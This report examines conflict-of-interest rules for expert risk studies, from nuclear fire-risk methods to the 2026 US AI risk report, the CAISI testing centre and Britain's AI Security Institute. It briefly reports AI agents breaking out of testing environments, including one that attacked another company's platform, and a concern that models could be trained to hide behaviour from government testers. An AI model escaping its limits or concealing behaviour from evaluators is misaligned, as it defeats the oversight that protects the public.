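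Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law, also applies to special government employees, whom an agency expects to work for it on no more than 130 days in a year, with or without pay. Most outside scientists on advisory committees have this status. Agencies appoint other members as representatives, who speak for an industry or another interested group. Representatives are not government employees, so section 208 doesn't apply to them. An agency could appoint the same reactor engineer under either status, but everyone would know that an engineer appointed as a representative spoke for the industry.

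An official with a conflict can take part if they get a waiver, which usually requires whoever appointed them to decide that the interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. For special government employees on advisory committees, a second test is whether the need for their services outweighs the potential for a conflict. This is the right comparison, but the law doesn't specify a method for making it. The drug-committee vote studies suggest being more careful with someone whose only tie is to the company under review, but the statute doesn't make this distinction.

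Committee members often don't need a waiver. The Office of Government Ethics exempts special government employees on advisory committees when a matter affects their employer only as one member of a class. So a power company's engineer could advise on fire rules for every American reactor, but not on the company's own licence. The exemption doesn't cover stock the engineer owns in the company.

This seems to measure the wrong thing for a study of a whole technology, because the engineer's employer still gains from a low risk estimate even if its rivals gain too.

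Section 208 also does little to stop officials from favouring possible future employers, because it applies only once they are negotiating for a job or have an arrangement with the new employer. The patent examiners who favoured their future employers may have done so long before anyone discussed a job. A related law, section 207, bars former officials from representing a new employer before the government on specific matters they handled, but they can usually still take the job.

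### Who may second staff to the government

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets some outside organisations place staff in federal agencies temporarily. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* lists them as state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres, and certain nonprofits that advise or do research for governments or universities. Companies are not on the list, so Boeing could not second an engineer to the FAA this way. A nonprofit with industry donors might qualify.

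The person must have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days. An assignment can last two years and be extended by up to two more. The agency that wants the person decides whether the nonprofit is eligible, using documents such as its bylaws and proof of its tax status, but it doesn't have to ask for a list of donors. Once one agency has approved a nonprofit, others can rely on that approval indefinitely, according to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the government's personnel office (OPM).

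The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost of a secondment. OPM advises that the side that benefits more should pay the larger share, but an outside organisation can pay the whole salary of someone who works in government. Seconded staff may lead projects and assign work, but they can't formally appraise staff. Sections 208 and 209 both apply to them. Section 209 bans outside pay for government work, but the secondment law lets the home organisation keep paying its employee, so section 209 mainly stops payments from anyone else.

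A dispute about White House advisers on AI shows how little these rules cover donors. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he brought in Benjamin Buchanan on secondment from the center to work on AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that almost all of the center's money came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep those limits.

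Critics see secondments as a way for industry to influence policy from inside. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz argued that large AI companies were using them to promote their own "anti-competitive agenda". Cruz also objected that agencies did not have to report secondments to the Office of Personnel Management, which makes it hard for outsiders to know how common they are.

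Buchanan replied that they had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the President and senior White House staff. They also said that both the Biden and Trump administrations had brought in AI experts this way. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so the foundation did not fund the White House work. Donors also tend to support people who already agree with them. Buchanan may have favoured the chip limits simply because they thought China was a threat.

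Both sides could be right on their main point. Section 208 would have stopped Buchanan from working on matters that affected Georgetown's finances, but it doesn't cover a donor's investments. The critics have shown a chain of connections, but not that anyone acted on it. Their concern about selection is more plausible, because a donor who pays for most of a think tank has some say over which experts are available when the government needs one, and can influence the think tank's outlook without instructing anyone.

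Advisers who later move to AI companies raise a separate problem, the prospect of future jobs. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Buchanan was advising Anthropic by May 2025. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reported that Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on technology in 2025, joined OpenAI in June 2026. Neither move is evidence that the earlier advice was biased. But anyone who advises a government on AI can now see that such jobs exist, and the conflict-of-interest law doesn't apply to merely hoping for one.

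### The National Academies and their European counterpart

The National Academies are private, nonprofit bodies that carry out many studies for the US government. Their committees have their own legal standard, which requires the Academies to make their "best efforts" to avoid conflicts of interest unless a conflict is unavoidable and they disclose it promptly. ORI, the federal research integrity office, reproduces the wording.

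The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) treats bias and financial conflict differently. Someone with strong views may join a committee if new evidence could still change their mind, though the Academies may add people who disagree with them. The policy bars anyone with a financial conflict, including people who currently work for an affected company, advise it for pay or serve as its expert witness. Investments worth $15,000 or more also count as a conflict.

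The distinction makes sense because other members can argue with an openly stated view. A financial interest is harder to correct for, since even the person who has it may not know which judgements it has affected.

A conflict counts as unavoidable only if the Academies can't find another person who has the necessary expertise, is available and has no conflict. This test is better than the one for a federal waiver in one respect, because it requires someone to look for an alternative. For a study of reactors in general, the Academies might find a retired engineer or one from abroad. For a study of a single plant, nearly everyone with the right knowledge works for the owner, so most conflicts could easily count as unavoidable. The Academies must disclose an unavoidable conflict on their website and in the final report, as they did in an appendix to *Toward Equitable Innovation in Health and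 Medicine* (2023).

The policy requires experts to disclose ties that ended within the past five years, but those ties don't disqualify them. It has no rule on future jobs. A sponsor's employee may join a study only if they bring unique expertise and have no part in the sponsor's policy on the subject. That rule would probably have kept some Atomic Energy Commission staff off the Reactor Safety Study, whose misleading summary came mostly from the commission, its sponsor.

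These rules depend on people declaring their ties. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO, 2021), a watchdog group, found that seven members of an Academies committee on wasted medicines had ties to drug companies that the public had not been told about. It reported that one was then working as an expert witness for Merck at $875 an hour. Two other members had conflicts that the Academies had declared unavoidable. The committee worked before the present policy took effect, but a stricter definition of conflict would not have helped if nobody had declared the ties.

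The European Food Safety Authority, which reviewed glyphosate, has set stricter limits on industry involvement. Under the independence policy it adopted in 2017, people who worked for an affected company could not sit on its scientific panels, and those who left the company had to wait two years before working on related matters. Industry money could make up no more than 25% of an expert's research budget. The authority could still invite a company scientist as a "hearing expert", who answered questions but did not help draft or adopt the opinion.

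This arrangement keeps much of the company scientists' knowledge but removes their control over the text, and the waiting period deals with recent jobs better than disclosure does. But it regulates only people, so no rule about panel membership would have stopped German officials from copying the glyphosate companies' dossier.

### The fire-risk method of 2005

Joint authorship raises a different problem, because an industry body takes part as an institution. In 2005 the NRC's research office and the power companies' Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published their joint fire-risk method. In simplified form, an analyst multiplies four numbers for each possible fire:

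core melts per year = fires per year × share that become severe × chance that nobody puts the fire out in time × chance that the damage leads to a core melt

With invented figures, this might be:

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.000001

That is one core melt per million years. If the method doubled each of the first three numbers, the result would be eight times too high. Since July 2004, the NRC had allowed power companies to replace its fixed fire-protection rules with a standard based partly on risk. The companies therefore had money at stake, because a higher estimate could mean more expensive changes to a plant.

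A 1997 memorandum governed cooperation between the NRC and the industry. The NRC had less money for research and wanted to share costs. *Plan for Increased Cooperative Research with Industry and Other Federal Agencies* (Callan, 1997) presented a draft under which joint projects would generally be limited to basic data, and the NRC and the industry would decide separately how to apply the data to regulation. A board with two people from each side would choose the projects by mutual agreement, so either side could block a joint project, though the NRC could still do the research alone.

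A fire-risk method contains judgements about fires and sprinklers as well as data. *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire PRA Methodology for Nuclear Power Facilities* warns that it is not a regulatory requirement and that the NRC research office's participation doesn't imply approval of any application. But its foreword says the methods are expected to form a basis for fire-protection analyses. An NRC official reviewing a plant's fire study would have found it awkward to reject a method with the NRC's name on the cover. The memorandum left the decision to the regulator, but the joint work had already settled many of the questions behind that decision.

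Two teams wrote the method, one for the NRC and one for EPRI. Each had a manager and experts on fire, plant systems, electrical circuits and human error. Experts from one team worked in pairs with experts from the other. If a pair disagreed, the team managers tried to settle it, and then the sponsors' project managers did. If that failed, the NRC and EPRI could each publish its own position. The teams had some lively arguments but never used this option.

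That could mean the procedure worked, since people may compromise more readily when the other side can publish a dissent. It could also mean the two teams already thought alike. Three of the five people on EPRI's team and one of the five on the NRC's came from the same contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, which the memorandum allowed by having no rule against it.

The peer reviewers came from the participating power companies and a reactor owners' group, and the teams adopted most of their recommendations. People outside the project could comment on a public draft, and another branch of the NRC did so in the 53-page *SPLB Comments Based on Review of NUREG/CR-6850* (Gallucci, 2005).

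Although industry had contributed a great deal to the method, it soon complained that the method overstated the risk. In December 2009 the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote to the NRC's chairman that the results did not match experience at real plants. Pietrangelo (2009), who wrote the letter, said the method implied that more than 100 severe fires should already have occurred and spread.

This is a much better test than Three Mile Island was for the Reactor Safety Study, because severe fires are more common than core melts. If the true average were 100 severe fires, chance would usually produce between 80 and 120, so a much lower count would be strong evidence that something was wrong. The fault might lie in the method or in the count, which depends on how completely the plants reported their fires and which ones analysts classed as severe.

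The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing group of outside experts, discussed the dispute in hearings. The transcript of one hearing lists speakers from the Nuclear Energy Institute, EPRI and an industry consulting firm before the NRC's own staff. At a later hearing, according to its transcript, EPRI presented a technical paper and Steve Nowlen of Sandia National Laboratories gave the NRC staff's view of it. Nowlen had managed the NRC's team on the 2005 method, so the regulator relied on an author of the method to help defend it. Even so, the advisory-committee system was useful here because it lets anyone read the arguments.

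The industry's complaint that the method overstated fire risk was self-interested but may well have been right. Engineers often choose a cautious figure when they are unsure, and those choices compound. The fire record is too sparse to show exactly how large the overstatement was. EPRI's experts could have recorded a dissent in 2005 and did not, which suggests that they noticed the problem only after plants began using the method. The case is therefore some evidence against the fear that industry co-authors always push estimates down. We don't know what the NRC would have written alone, though it might have been even more cautious.

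The NRC and EPRI continued to revise the method together and issued a supplement in September 2010. In the NRC's *Quantitative Risk Assessment Based on Reference Plants*, NRC staff later compared a new treatment of electrical arc faults with the old one.

The NRC and EPRI tightened their memorandum. The 2007 *Memorandum of Understanding* forbids them to interpret results or draw conclusions together and forbids EPRI to act as an adviser to the NRC. The 2021 *Memorandum of Understanding* keeps these bans. The bans protect the final regulatory decision but not the choices that analysts make inside a method. Meetings under the memorandum are generally closed if they involve company secrets or unverified results, so outsiders may not see those choices until the two sides publish.

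### What each rule can catch

| Rule | Current money | Future jobs | Shared outlook | Control of scope | Control of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory-committee law | No | No | Partly, through balance | Partly, through a public charter | Only if the full committee debates it in public |
| Financial-conflict law | Yes, unless exempt or waived | Only once negotiations begin | No | No | No |
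| Secondment law | Keeps companies out, but not their donors' money | No | No | No | No |
| National Academies' policy | Yes, unless unavoidable | No | Partly, by adding opposing views | No | Partly, by limiting sponsors' staff |
| European Food Safety Authority's 2017 policy | Yes | No, but it covers recent jobs | No | No | Partly, because conflicted experts can't draft |
| NRC and EPRI memorandum | No | No | No | No, because both sides choose the projects | Partly, because the NRC draws its own regulatory conclusions |

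If Japan's tsunami subcommittee, which included power company engineers, had met in the United States, the American advisory-committee law would probably not have applied, because the government did not manage the group. Section 208 would not have applied to the company engineers, because they were not officials. The decision to leave the Fukushima earthquake source off the maps would not have broken either law.

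## The US government's AI risk report and AI testing centre

The American advisory-committee law covers the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In October 2026 a White House task force asked the council for a report on the risks of AI. Most of the council's members run or invest in technology companies. The government also has a small AI testing centre with its own technical staff, but during 2026 the White House removed the centre's director, stopped it from publishing and took closer control of its work.

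### The report and its deadline

President Trump, who calls AI "super intelligence", announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and agreed the same day to commission the council's report. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three subjects: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications; and "model control and accountability". Dual-use applications have both peaceful and harmful purposes. A model that helps to design medicines, for example, might also help to design poisons. Model control presumably covers AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

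The task force deserves credit for including model control, because it concerns failures of the companies' own products. A study designed to please the companies might have dealt only with criminals and foreign spies who misuse those products. But model control would have been hard to leave out because of an incident over the summer. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* recounts that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke out of its testing environment and attacked another company's platform.

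The list may also grow, since the council will evaluate these "and other concerns", according to the White House account that NDTV carried. Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) reports that the Department of Labor will instead handle effects on jobs and the economy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that the administration treats model safety as a matter of national security, which overshadows risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights.

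The task force has 120 days from its first meeting, until about 12 February 2027, and it can extend its own work. The White House does not seem to have set a separate deadline for the council. The Reactor Safety Study took three years and about 70 person-years of work, so the council can hardly do much original analysis in four months. It will have to rely on evidence that others have already collected, much of which belongs to the AI companies.

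The administration postponed the council's 6 November meeting without giving a reason. CNA's *Trump administration delays meeting of high-profile tech panel* reports that the new date was 13 November. Technology shares had fallen sharply the day before the planned meeting, partly because investors feared that a Democratic Congress would slow AI development, but no public evidence links the fall to the postponement. The council does not appear to have published the report by early December.

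### The members and their stakes

The White House appointed the first 13 members on 25 March 2026. R&D World (2026) examined how each stood to gain from AI.

| Member | Position in March 2026 | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder, Alphabet | Returned from retirement in 2023 to lead Google's AI response |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | Meta spent $37 billion on AI infrastructure |
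| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | Data centres and AI brought in nearly 90% of Nvidia's $216 billion revenue |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive, AMD | Sells data-centre chips in competition with Nvidia |
| Michael Dell | Chief executive, Dell | Dell had unfilled orders for over $43 billion of AI servers |
| Larry Ellison and Safra Catz | Executives, Oracle | Oracle has a partnership with OpenAI worth over $300 billion |
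| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz | The firm has invested in OpenAI, Mistral and xAI |
| Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder, Coinbase and Paradigm | Paradigm invests in cryptocurrency and AI |
| Jacob DeWitte | Chief executive, Oklo | Oklo has a deal to supply nuclear power for Meta's data centres |
| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Data centres' demand for electricity helps the company attract funding |
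| David Friedberg | Chief executive, The Production Board | Less direct: invests in farming technology and biotechnology |
| John Martinis | Co-founder, Qolab | Less direct: develops quantum computers |

Huang has since resigned from Nvidia, according to a Bloomberg report that the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News relayed in November. The council's co-chairs are David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI adviser, will lead the risk study. Kratsios directs the White House science office.

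At the end of March, Brin, Zuckerberg, Ellison, Dell and Huang were worth a combined $874 billion. If a worrying report reduced those fortunes by 1%, they would lose about $8.7 billion. The National Academies would treat an investment of $15,000 in an affected company as a conflict of interest. The financial-conflict law may not help much, because it doesn't apply to very broad policy, which could easily include a report on AI in general.

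The drug-committee studies suggested that experts with ties to several competing companies are less biased than those tied only to the sponsor. That offers little reassurance here, because competitors can share an interest in growth. Huang and Su led rival chip makers, but both companies sell more chips if customers build more data centres, and Dell sells more servers. A finding that developers should slow down would hurt nearly everyone in the table.

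A council member's company could also gain from a report that exaggerated some hazards, particularly those posed by rivals' products. A large AI developer might welcome expensive safety rules if smaller competitors could not afford them, much as the railways benefited from the weight limits on trucks that Stigler studied. OpenAI has no seat on the council but has lobbied for a stronger government testing centre.

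### What executives know about hazards

The members' business experience should help with parts of the study. They know how fast companies can build data centres, what new chips will be able to do and which products are likely to appear next year. They could also order their own staff to provide information that an outsider would struggle to get. DeWitte's company develops nuclear reactors, so he presumably knows more about formal risk assessment than most people in the AI industry.

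The people who test a particular model are more likely than chief executives to know how it fails. Sayash Kapoor, who researches such tests, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may conclude that all went well, while someone who reads every step may find that the agent made a huge mistake along the way. Chief executives are unlikely to spend much time reading these records.

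Senior people can be badly wrong about their own products. Michael Teal, Boeing's chief project engineer on the 737 MAX, did not know that its flight-control software relied on one sensor, even though he worked much more closely on the aircraft than most of the council's members do on any AI model.

The council also seems short of specialists in biological weapons and in keeping AI models under control, two of its three subjects. None of its first 13 members is best known for work on either, though Friedberg invests in biotechnology. Martinis, the only academic among them, is a quantum physicist.

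The council could address this by consulting people who do that work. The task force has said it will talk to AI developers, consumer groups, civil liberties advocates and law enforcement agencies. Engineers from the companies could then tell the council about hazards without having a say in how it rates them. But a Google engineer will be giving evidence to a panel that includes a co-founder of Google. In a similar position, Boeing's delegated engineers kept quiet about the slow simulator response, so the council might learn more from confidential interviews that its members don't attend.

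Other government panels have included more people with technical jobs. In February 2026 the Energy Department named a 21-person science committee that includes William Dally of Nvidia, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind and Michael Mahoney, who does AI research at a national laboratory, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Adds AI Experience to New Science Committee* (2026). Dally and Kohli also work for companies with a lot of money at stake, so choosing them instead of their bosses would give the government more knowledge but would not remove the conflict of interest.

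President Biden's version of the council consisted of technologists and academics, including Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Laura Greene, a physics professor. FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI* describes how they approved a report on AI in scientific research after a public discussion of almost an hour. The report mostly covered how scientists could use AI, so it doesn't show how well a council with such members would assess AI's dangers.

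### The case for this membership

The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the members as the country's "foremost luminaries" in science and technology, whose recommendations should strengthen American leadership. The administration doesn't present them mainly as risk analysts. Clayton has argued that falling behind is a safety risk, because a country that leads in AI is better able to deal with dangers from its adversaries. On that view, it makes sense to consult the people whose work puts the country ahead.

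Officials have also said that the task force will rely mainly on industry to manage AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. If companies are to carry out most of the remedies, the government needs their leaders to agree to them. The joint aviation safety team is evidence for this, because its senior members could commit their own organisations to a remedy.

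But the aviation team left crash analysis to separate groups of specialists. The council has the senior people but no equivalent group, unless it has recruited one that the White House has not announced.

Critics can point to the council's purpose as well as its members' fortunes. A body meant to strengthen American leadership in technology has a reason to play down findings that would slow its development. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same problem when it sponsored the Reactor Safety Study.

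Sacks also began this study with a public position on model testing, one of the main remedies. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that White House advisers including Sacks had warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation. The National Academies might have balanced such a view by adding people who disagree. That would be especially valuable here because Sacks is leading the study and can influence its scope and summary.

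None of this proves that the report will understate the risks. In 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which agents broke out of their limits, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. When the report appears, readers can check whether it covers the incidents that researchers found first. It will be a bad sign if the report discusses only those that companies volunteered.

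### The testing centre's money and staff

The Commerce Department's centre could supply some of the technical knowledge the council lacks. It was called the AI Safety Institute under Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests frontier models, often before their release, for dangers such as helping users carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Companies give it access voluntarily, and neither the companies nor other parts of government have to act on its findings.

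The centre received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's funding at about $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. AP calculated that Britain's equivalent has eight times as much money, while Transformer's figure is almost six times. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

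Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, sponsored a bill that would make the centre permanent and provide $20 million, but he thinks it will eventually need close to $100 million a year. At a House hearing in July, Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more money and said people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty".

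These temporary postings would bring in recent knowledge of how companies train and test their models. They also create the problem that Tabakovic and Wollmann found among patent examiners, who were more lenient towards firms that later hired them. An AI tester on a two-year posting would probably expect to return to one of the few companies whose models the centre tests. Higher salaries and longer careers in government would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but they are hard to fund on $10 million a year.

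The centre is small, but Transformer reports that its technical staff are widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington. The best-known was Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who had led research at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to direct the centre. He had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile. The White House asked him to resign after four days.

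MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a legal battle with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, adds that some officials thought this feud led to the removal.

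It was reasonable to worry about the appointment, because Burns would have supervised tests of models from Anthropic, a former employer, and its competitors within weeks or months of leaving the company. The European Food Safety Authority made people wait two years in comparable cases. If the White House had objected for this reason, though, it could have barred Burns from decisions about Anthropic and put another official in charge of testing its models.

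Its other appointments suggest that a tie to the industry was not the main objection. A few weeks earlier, it had put Brin and Zuckerberg on the science council while their companies were developing rival models. The director of a testing centre should perhaps meet a stricter standard than an adviser, but Burns had already left Anthropic, while the council members still had stakes in their companies. The reported reasons fit a political dispute with one company better than a general rule about conflicts of interest.

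The White House replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. Fall had much more experience of government and no obvious stake in an AI company, but less direct experience of building frontier models. The government gave up that experience without first trying a narrower restriction, though nobody can say whether Burns would have found hazards that Fall missed. Other researchers at AI companies may now be less willing to leave a well-paid job for one that could end in a week.

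AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that Fall resigned after a few months without giving a reason. Since then the centre's acting director has been the head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Control from above

The centre used to share its findings with the public and other researchers. In May 2026, White House officials told it to take down an announcement about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. In June, the administration told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. The Wall Street Journal named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials behind the June instruction. They wanted publication to stop while the government implemented a new executive order on AI. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August, and the centre had still not resumed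 publishing its reports in November.

Security officials could have had good reasons for some secrecy. By then Anthropic had a model capable of carrying out cyberattacks, and a detailed account of how testers got past its safeguards might have helped criminals do the same. That would justify delaying publication or removing technical details, but it is less clear why the centre would need to stop issuing public reports altogether.

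As far as anyone has reported, AI companies were not behind the halt. OpenAI lobbied for the centre, both in talks with officials and in a policy paper that called for it to have more money and responsibilities. OpenAI had its own interest in this, since companies worried that national-security officials might judge their models too risky and delay releases. They probably preferred to be supervised by a small civilian centre that relied on their cooperation. Even so, the public would have learned more about AI risks if OpenAI had succeeded.

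CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a summary of reporting by The Information, described a plan in October to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Kratsios, whom the commerce secretary had invited about six months earlier to manage the centre jointly. A White House official said the change was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told AP that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

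Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the centre had little influence where it was. In June the government used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models. The centre seems to have tested one of them days beforehand, but according to Transformer its results had little effect on the decision. Its testers may at least get a hearing if they work near the President's advisers.

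Critics fear that political officials will change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result, but nobody outside the government can check, because the centre no longer publishes its assessments. An informal reporting line makes checking even harder, since it may leave no record of who asked for a change.

Kratsios's position weakens another safeguard, because he co-chairs the council that is writing the risk report and also helps to manage the centre that could contradict it. In Japan, Ibaraki Prefecture's separate tsunami estimate led a power company to raise its walls, partly because the prefecture did not answer to the company or its regulator. The centre could play a similar role for AI only if it could publish results that Kratsios and Sacks disliked.

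Most of the known pressure on the centre came from the White House, so this case doesn't fit the usual theory of capture well, which Carpenter and Moss test by asking whether industry pushed policy away from the public interest. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would have done nothing about that pressure. A law making the centre permanent would help somewhat, but its staff would also need a legal right to publish, and its director would need some protection from dismissal.

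### Paul Christiano's two roles

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which controls the company, appointed Christiano to its board. He joined the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI and became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He also kept a government job as a senior technical adviser. The OpenAI Foundation says that job is at the testing centre, while Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that he had left the centre but still advised an office in the Commerce Department.

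According to the foundation, Christiano will recuse himself in his government role from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal from evaluations is more important because the conflict-of-interest law would probably have kept him away from OpenAI's affairs anyway. It also covers evaluations of Google and Anthropic models, where a harsh result could benefit OpenAI.

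The recusal leaves two gaps. First, an adviser who takes no part in evaluations may still help to write general standards or testing methods, and the fire-risk method showed how far such choices can affect later studies. Second, a recusal limits Christiano's work for the government, but he already knows how its tests work and may know confidential details about other companies' models. Secrecy rules may stop him from passing this on to OpenAI, but he will still know which kinds of failure the government looks for.

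The recusal protects the government's tests of frontier models from a conflict of interest, but it also deprives the government of most of the expertise that made Christiano useful. He had designed and run those tests, and he can no longer take part in them.

Christiano's stated reasons for joining don't suggest that he has come to share the industry's outlook. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and says the industry is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He wants outsiders to judge all developers by behaviour and results they can verify themselves. Few companies that only wanted reassurance would choose a director with these views.

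Some people in AI safety were still unhappy with the move. One critic, commenting on a copy of the statement posted on the forum LessWrong as *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with less integrity. This argument is close to Kwak's idea of cultural capture. The comment is only one person's opinion, and Christiano's forecasts were gloomy on the day he joined. After he has spent a few years on the board, it will be easier to judge whether his forecasts have stayed independent of OpenAI's interests.

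Other officials have made similar moves. Financial News lists Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, who became a director of Anthropic, and Matt Clifford, who left the chair of a British government research agency to join Anthropic too. The government can't easily stop people from leaving, and a long ban on such jobs would make it even harder to recruit them. Christiano's case is less common because he did not fully leave.

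### Audits that the companies arrange

The White House has also asked companies to organise part of the risk assessment themselves. At the end of September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". It has "four layers of controls and audits" (quoted in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). These include the company's own evaluations, an audit by an outside firm and a review by its board.

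On 3 December the task force met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a review by an independent committee of its board by 31 January 2027. If the task force keeps to its original deadline, an auditor hired on 31 December will have only six weeks before then, so the council is unlikely to get much from these audits in time for its report.

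Under this arrangement the company picks its own assessor. An auditor that finds too many problems may lose the contract, and AP notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. Boeing paid the engineers who checked its aircraft for the government, but the regulator at least had legal power over the final certificate.

Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government keeps the ability to check compliance and enforce the law. He says in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that officials won't "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves. Government checks would be a real safeguard if there were enough people to do them. If the testing centre spent its whole $10 million on the six companies at the December meeting, it would have less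 than $1.7 million for each.

Reports of accidents and near misses may be an easier way to learn what the companies' engineers know. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is developing a system for AI companies to warn the government about break-ins, failed safeguards and similar problems. In October the task force's leaders threatened companies that reported late. By November, according to Shorouk News, task force officials were urging agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage more reporting.

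American airlines became more open about hazards under a similar promise, but it did not cover deliberate or reckless acts. A promise to AI companies would need the same exception. Otherwise a company could take serious risks with a model, report the damage afterwards and avoid the consequences.

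## Proposals for staffing frontier AI risk assessment

Most proposals for assessing frontier AI try to use what company engineers know without letting the companies control the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has worked this way since 2023. Its testers are public employees, including researchers hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they examine models that the companies supply voluntarily.

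### Britain's institute

In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree to let officials test their models before release. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the new testing body had £100 million of public money, about ten times the budget of its American equivalent. In 2026 its budget was still several times larger than the American body's. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their launch.

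The agreement did not define "access". Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. The companies refused, and the officials dropped the request because they could run their planned tests through a chat interface.

That created another problem. The models would run on the companies' own computers, so employees might watch the tests and then train a model to hide the behaviour the testers were looking for. As a compromise, the companies kept no logs of the tests and did not make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers entered no classified information. To learn whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, they asked it about a harmless one that takes similar laboratory skill.

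Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that such tests could not confidently rule out every risk, and that some of the necessary experiments could probably be run only inside the companies. The institute therefore reports dangers but doesn't certify models as safe.

A company can't dismiss a British official, but it can end the official's work on its models by no longer supplying them. Irving said the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". For reasons of security and commercial secrecy, the institute often keeps private both its results and whether a company acted on them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the wish to stay on good terms has made the institute lenient.

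Ian Hogarth, the institute's first chair, was a technology investor with shares in several AI companies. The government dealt with these holdings more thoroughly than the American waiver system usually would. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from those in Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company outside the institute's scope.

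He sold the shares for what they were worth in June 2023, when he took the job. If a stake was worth £1 million then and £5 million when he sold it, he would receive £1 million, so he could not profit from anything the institute did in between. An ordinary sale would have let him keep the £4 million gain, some of which might have come from a favourable test result.

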